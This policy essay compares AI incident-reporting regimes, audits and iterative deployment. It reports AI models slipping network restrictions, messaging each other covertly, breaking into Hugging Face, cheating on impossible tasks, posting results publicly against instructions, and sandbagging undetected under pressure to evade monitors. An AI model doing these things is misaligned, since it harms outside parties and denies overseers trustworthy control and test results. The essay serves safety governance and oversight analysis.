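In the EU, the company would not have to file an incident report, because no serious harm occurred. But it would have to consider the test when assessing the model before release, and include the relevant results in its Model Report. The code also counts near misses involving similar models as a possible reason to update a report, so if the company already sold a similar model, it might have to reconsider whether that model was safe. It would have to send any updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving the update.

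If the model had instead copied its own weights to an outside computer, the European code would count this as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company would have to report it within five days. California's clause on stolen weights applies only if someone dies or is injured, so the company would again have to determine whether the model had used deception.

None of these laws would automatically stop the test or delay the release. They also wouldn't require the company to warn other developers, whose models might do the same thing.

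### Which powers are missing

| Power | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Protected near-miss reports | No, but some whistleblowers have protection | No | No, but near misses can require a new Model Report |
| Independent investigation | No | No | Partly: the AI Office can demand documents and test models |
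| Review before release | By the developer only | By the developer only | By the developer, which sends its report to the AI Office |
| Authority to halt | No | No, except for failing to register | Yes, for models on the market |

All three regimes require reports, but none protects near-miss reports or requires approval before release. California is stricter with robotaxis than with frontier models in one respect. Its DMV could take Waymo off the freeways by restricting the company's permit, whereas a developer needs no permit to release a frontier model.

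European officials can investigate, but they would lack the NTSB's independence. If a model the AI Office had already reviewed caused a disaster, the office would be examining its own judgment along with the company's. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 does not give it the power to demand a company's records.

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. Such a board could obtain chat logs and earlier versions of a model, interview staff, and publish its findings without having to decide whom to punish. Without one, most of what the public knows about the Cruise crash comes from a law firm Cruise hired, and the evidence about ChatGPT and suicide comes largely from the two sides in a lawsuit.

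A board would be less useful for AI than for aviation in some ways. A plane crash happens at a known time and leaves wreckage, while harm from a chatbot may build up over months in private conversations. A board would also need staff who understood frontier models, and AI companies compete for the same people. The board could start with the few incidents that developers already have to report.

### What makes incident reports useful

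*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares official definitions of an incident with those used by public databases and finds that they differ on whether a near miss counts. It also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them to detect danger.

It is also unclear where one incident ends and the next begins, which may determine whether harm meets SB 53's thresholds. Suppose a model acting without human oversight steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies. The total damage of $2 billion passes the threshold for a catastrophe if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft falls far below it if they count separately.

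A company also has to notice a failure before it can report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that relied on automated alerts alone would therefore learn of many failures late or not at all. Some evidence of harm never reaches the developer, because other companies build its model into their products and each sees only its own users. To find the cause of a failure, investigators need to know what the user typed, what the system did, which version was running and who had approved it. Companies have to save these records before anything goes wrong, but keeping more conversations puts users' privacy at greater risk.

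The AI Incident Database is a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, so it doesn't rely on developers. It includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD runs a similar monitor based on news reports, but its definition requires actual harm, so the two can give different totals for the same period. Neither is likely to include a dangerous test that a company did not disclose. Either count could also rise only because journalists were paying more attention.

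The AI Incident Database uses several systems to classify causes and harms. Sidhu and colleagues think having several can be useful because people can use them to answer different questions. But the database's editors have not applied any of the systems to every case, so nobody can use the database to say reliably whether one cause of failure has become more common.

### Audits by outsiders

Reports include only what a company has noticed and chosen to classify as an incident. An auditor could look for what the company missed or left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training records and interviews with staff. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside has access to it.

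Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first, which they call the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend this level for frontier AI in general, and want the leading developers to move soon to the second, where auditors see more and take less on trust. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

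An audit can also go out of date within days because developers change their models so often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to expire when those assumptions stop being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model was safe to release with a certain filter in place. If the company replaced the filter, the finding would not count until someone had tested the new one.

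The biggest weakness of outside audits is that the company being audited may pay the auditor. Boeing likewise paid the employees who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf. Brundage and colleagues propose limits on moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies, and a body that could take away a bad auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Some of these researchers work for organizations that test or insure AI and could gain from more auditing. But the case for outside checks does not depend on their word, since AECL and Cruise both gave outsiders accounts that an auditor with access to the companies' records could have challenged.

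### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, but wants legislation that would:

- require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models
- have outsiders test the models
- place evaluators inside the companies
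- let the government block risky training
- make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one

The last two would fill a gap in all three existing regimes. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market may not help with a model that a company uses only internally. A company can use a new model to help develop its successor long before it sells the new model. If the new model has a hidden fault, it could introduce errors into the successor's code or training data, and withdrawing the new model later would not remove them.

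A 90-day wait would be long enough to repeat the tests, examine the model's work and let outsiders look for problems, but not to find every rare fault. A developer that made two such advances a year would spend 120 to 180 days under the restriction, although it could keep using older models. Competitors in countries without the rule could use the time to catch up. The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger" that a company cannot avoid by taking several smaller steps.

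David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public. Leading companies can benefit from costly rules if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

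This is a serious objection, since Amodei runs one of the companies that would help shape the rules, but it is stronger against some versions of the plan than others. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California does from some duties with its $500 million threshold, though a small company may also build a dangerous model. The wait would delay the leading developers most, because they are building much stronger models. Capture is more likely to happen through the evaluators. If the companies chose them, paid them or could dismiss them, the evaluators would have reason to approve what they saw, and the government would be relying on their judgment when it decided whether to block a training run.

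## Is learning from deployment safe enough for frontier AI?

Learning from deployment is safe enough for most wrong chatbot answers, because users notice many of them and the harm is usually small. It is not enough by itself for failures that could kill many people or leave a developer unable to control its own model. OpenAI, which has set out the case for iterative deployment in detail, now partly agrees. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no AI company understood how to align its models (get them to do what people intend) and monitor them well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer.

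### Why OpenAI releases models to learn from them

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the main reasons for learning from deployment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a person. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first so that it would face fewer situations with just "one shot to get it right". Each release would show how models fail in real use. It would also give people and governments time to adapt and write rules while mistakes still did fairly little harm.

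There is good evidence that laboratory testing misses failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Deployment revealed these errors but also exposed patients to them.

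Withholding models has drawbacks too. People lose whatever help the models would have given them, and a few companies keep the most powerful technology to themselves. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that this approach suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That doesn't make the approach wrong, but the claim that society adapts between releases is weaker than the claim about laboratories. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, which is too little time for any legislature to study one model and write rules for the next.

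### How OpenAI's position changed

In 2019, OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model because it feared people would misuse it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains that the company expected at the time that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated weak systems with great caution. By 2025, it instead expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and expected to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

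Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The document did allow for exceptions if a model became too risky. OpenAI might then offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (April 2026), called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but also wrote that no AI company could ensure a good future alone. He expanded iterative deployment into a goal of resilience, including defenses against pathogens that AI might help create. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

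After a serious security incident in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. By September, Pachocki wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing. OpenAI still releases its models widely, but it now places more emphasis on limited, monitored use before release and on being able to stop.

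### Failures without a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will have no chance to repair the most important failure. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* points out that scientists can usually try again as many times as they need. For decades, researchers built neural networks around one mathematical function before widely adopting a simpler one that worked better, and the delay was not disastrous. But an AI that could overpower the people trying to correct it would have to be safe on "the first critical try". Yudkowsky does not claim that this is impossible, but he thinks people are not on course to solve the problem in time.

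The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier argued more generally that people learned to manage car accidents and epidemics by living through many of them, but cannot learn this way from a disaster that permanently cripples civilization.

The logic is sound, but people disagree about how likely an unrecoverable disaster is and whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster. Over 20 releases, the total risk is about 18%. But if the developer learns enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total stays below 2% however many releases follow. OpenAI's approach depends on that kind of learning, though OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 document that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

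Governments face the same problem if they wait for proof of harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that some harms from AI may be irreversible. They recommend that policymakers use predictions, simulations and the history of other technologies, as well as evidence of harm that has already occurred.

A developer can lose its second attempt in a more ordinary way, by losing control of a model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot patch other people's copies, see how they use them or switch them off. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from published models, and that thieves could steal weights a company meant to keep private. The EU could order a company to recall a published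 model, but that would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

Publishing weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and no company can cut off its users. If a model has no dangerous abilities, losing control of it does little harm. Altman is probably right about GPT-2, but experience with such a weak model is a poor guide to releasing one that can find unknown security flaws.

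### Would smaller failures give enough warning?

Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that weaker models will fail in smaller ways first, which will give developers time to fix the cause. This argument holds only if somebody notices the small failures, finds their cause and fixes it, and if the large failures would share that cause.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products do. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the restriction, left messages for one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

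OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using the messages and some models reaching the internet without permission. But the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were. They closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the models had found another way out. As with the first repair to the Therac-25, the company had fixed some faults and left the hazard in place. Its security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, about seven weeks after the team's first observations. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. The company later concluded that the current version of this software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

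The incident taught OpenAI something useful, because the same causes could plausibly lead to larger failures in a more capable model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. The models looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have contributed. OpenAI now trains models to stop when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

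OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra would get the same result if it had learned to behave well only in situations like the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

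Some large failures may have no smaller version for developers to learn from. If a model misbehaved only when it could succeed, it would look safe until then. Studying a minor failure, such as a chatbot's flattery, also doesn't tell developers whether the chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. Blocked requests for such help would be valuable near misses, but a company can see them only on models it runs itself.

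### Four failures compared

The four conditions for acceptable repair separate these failures more clearly than a general debate about deployment does.

| Failure | Does someone notice quickly? | Is the harm limited and repairable? | Do few people meet the fault first? | Does the fix work everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Often, if the user can check | Usually | No | Partly |
| Harm to a vulnerable user | Often not | No | No | Uncertain |
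| Help with a biological weapon | Perhaps not before an attack | No | One person may be enough | No, if the instructions or weights have spread |
| Model acting against its developer's wishes | Not if it hides its actions | Only in mild cases | One model can run as many copies | Not if a copy is out of reach |

Wrong answers don't meet some of the conditions, but most do so little harm that this hardly matters. A wrong answer about a drug dose, however, can injure someone before anyone checks it.

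When a chatbot harms a vulnerable user, the failure happens in private and may be fatal. Retraining may help, but the company cannot show that the failure is gone.

Instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous even if a model gives them to only one user. That user would still need materials and laboratory skill, which gives others some chance to intervene, but patching the model cannot take back the instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harmless case in which information was withdrawn too late. A model had found a faster way to train a small language model and was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it.

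In that case, too, a model acted against its developer's wishes, but OpenAI's method worked fairly well. OpenAI had given only a limited group of its staff access to the model. When problems appeared, it paused access, wrote new tests based on them, added monitoring and restored access. OpenAI published this account on July 20 as support for iterative deployment. On the same day, its investigators linked the company's models to the break-in at Hugging Face. In a severe case, a model might hide what it was doing, cause irreparable harm and copy itself beyond the company's reach, so all four conditions would fail together.

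### What a safety case would change

Brundage read OpenAI's 2025 position as a plan to release a model unless someone could show that it was dangerous. A safety case would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that the model was safe enough before releasing it.

A developer could argue that its model lacks the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. If the model has that knowledge, the developer would have to show that its safeguards keep people from getting it and that nobody can steal the weights. In that case, the developer could not publish the weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

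OpenAI did part of this work for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, then decided they were good enough. But OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision itself. Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than many consumer products.

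Developers also lack evidence about rare failures and determined attackers. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring should make the real figure much lower, but OpenAI can't calculate it without knowing how often these protections fail together. Butler and Finelli's example of 27 programs with overlapping failures is a reason not to assume that the protections fail independently.

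Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence that developers gather before release. Pachocki also writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize from training to new situations. Without one, developers cannot be confident that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

### What staged access can reveal

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected customers in June 2026, after a request from the Trump administration. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that these customers needed clearance from the US government. OpenAI released the model more widely 13 days later, after it said the government had approved the release, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Anthropic had briefly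 disabled two of its models after the Commerce Department banned foreign access to them. The government lifted the restrictions after talks that led Anthropic to add safeguards. US officials can therefore interrupt a deployment even without a law written for that purpose, but companies may not know in advance what standard they have to meet.

A thirteen-day preview is a short test for rare failures. Suppose 10,000 people each make 20 requests a day during the preview, and none of the 2.6 million requests causes serious harm. The developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 870,000. But a rate just under that limit would still cause about 115 serious failures a day if the public made 100 million requests daily. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised wider access to GPT-6 Astra "in the coming days".

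Previews are even less useful for measuring misuse, because approved customers are unlikely to be trying to build weapons. But previews can give defenders a head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave businesses access first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. The head start may be brief, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

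Staged access also starts too late to prevent harm during testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were not serving customers at the time, and the main one was never intended for release. Amodei's proposed waiting period would cover some of the testing stage.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want several kinds of defense, including alignment. They call resilience the most neglected and say it "must become central". Altman and Pachocki, who also favor resilience, compare it to the seatbelts, driver's licenses and crash tests that made cars safe enough for widespread use.

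Resilience could include better disease surveillance, treatments that work against many pathogens, and using AI to fix flaws in widely used software. Such measures would make repair easier because, for example, surveillance would help people notice an attack sooner and a ready treatment would limit the harm. These measures would also protect against harm from a stolen model or one from a careless developer, which a safety case at OpenAI could not do.

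Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials may hold back new treatments, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They accept that slowing AI can buy time but criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example. The airline reporting system supports their point because it was a new institution that helped people learn from mistakes no engineer had predicted.

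The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that governments can improve resilience without restricting what companies release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. One explanation, from Mengesha (2026) in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that everyone shares the benefits while a few organizations bear the costs. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organizations agree in advance how they will respond together. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption is outpacing protection in US critical infrastructure.

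Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to limit the speed of AI's effects. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform whole industries overnight, but it is less reassuring about attacks. An attacker does not have to wait for hospitals or power companies to reorganize, and slow institutions also build defenses slowly. Resilience is worth funding whether or not companies restrict their models, but defenses that do not exist yet cannot justify releasing a model that would be unsafe without them.

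### Where the comparison with machines and aircraft breaks down

Accidents with machines and aircraft are a good guide to how organizations fail. OpenAI missed warnings in May, much as AECL did with unexplained malfunctions and NASA did with loose insulation. These accidents are a less reliable guide to AI itself.

Unlike the Therac-25, OpenAI's models looked for ways around barriers and found several. Engineers who build an interlock for an AI model therefore have to plan for something closer to an intelligent attacker than to a broken switch. They also can't list every hazard in advance, because a general-purpose model has no single job. And they have no faulty line of code to correct because, as Pachocki puts it, AI is "grown more than designed".

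Aviation had decades to learn from crashes, the worst of which killed several hundred people. Frontier models change within months, and nobody can set a similar upper limit on the damage a model might do.

Other differences favor AI. A developer can run millions of test conversations before a release without endangering anyone. OpenAI also replaced a faulty model for all its users in about a day, though it could do so only because it controlled every copy. Boeing could not have tested or repaired its aircraft so quickly.
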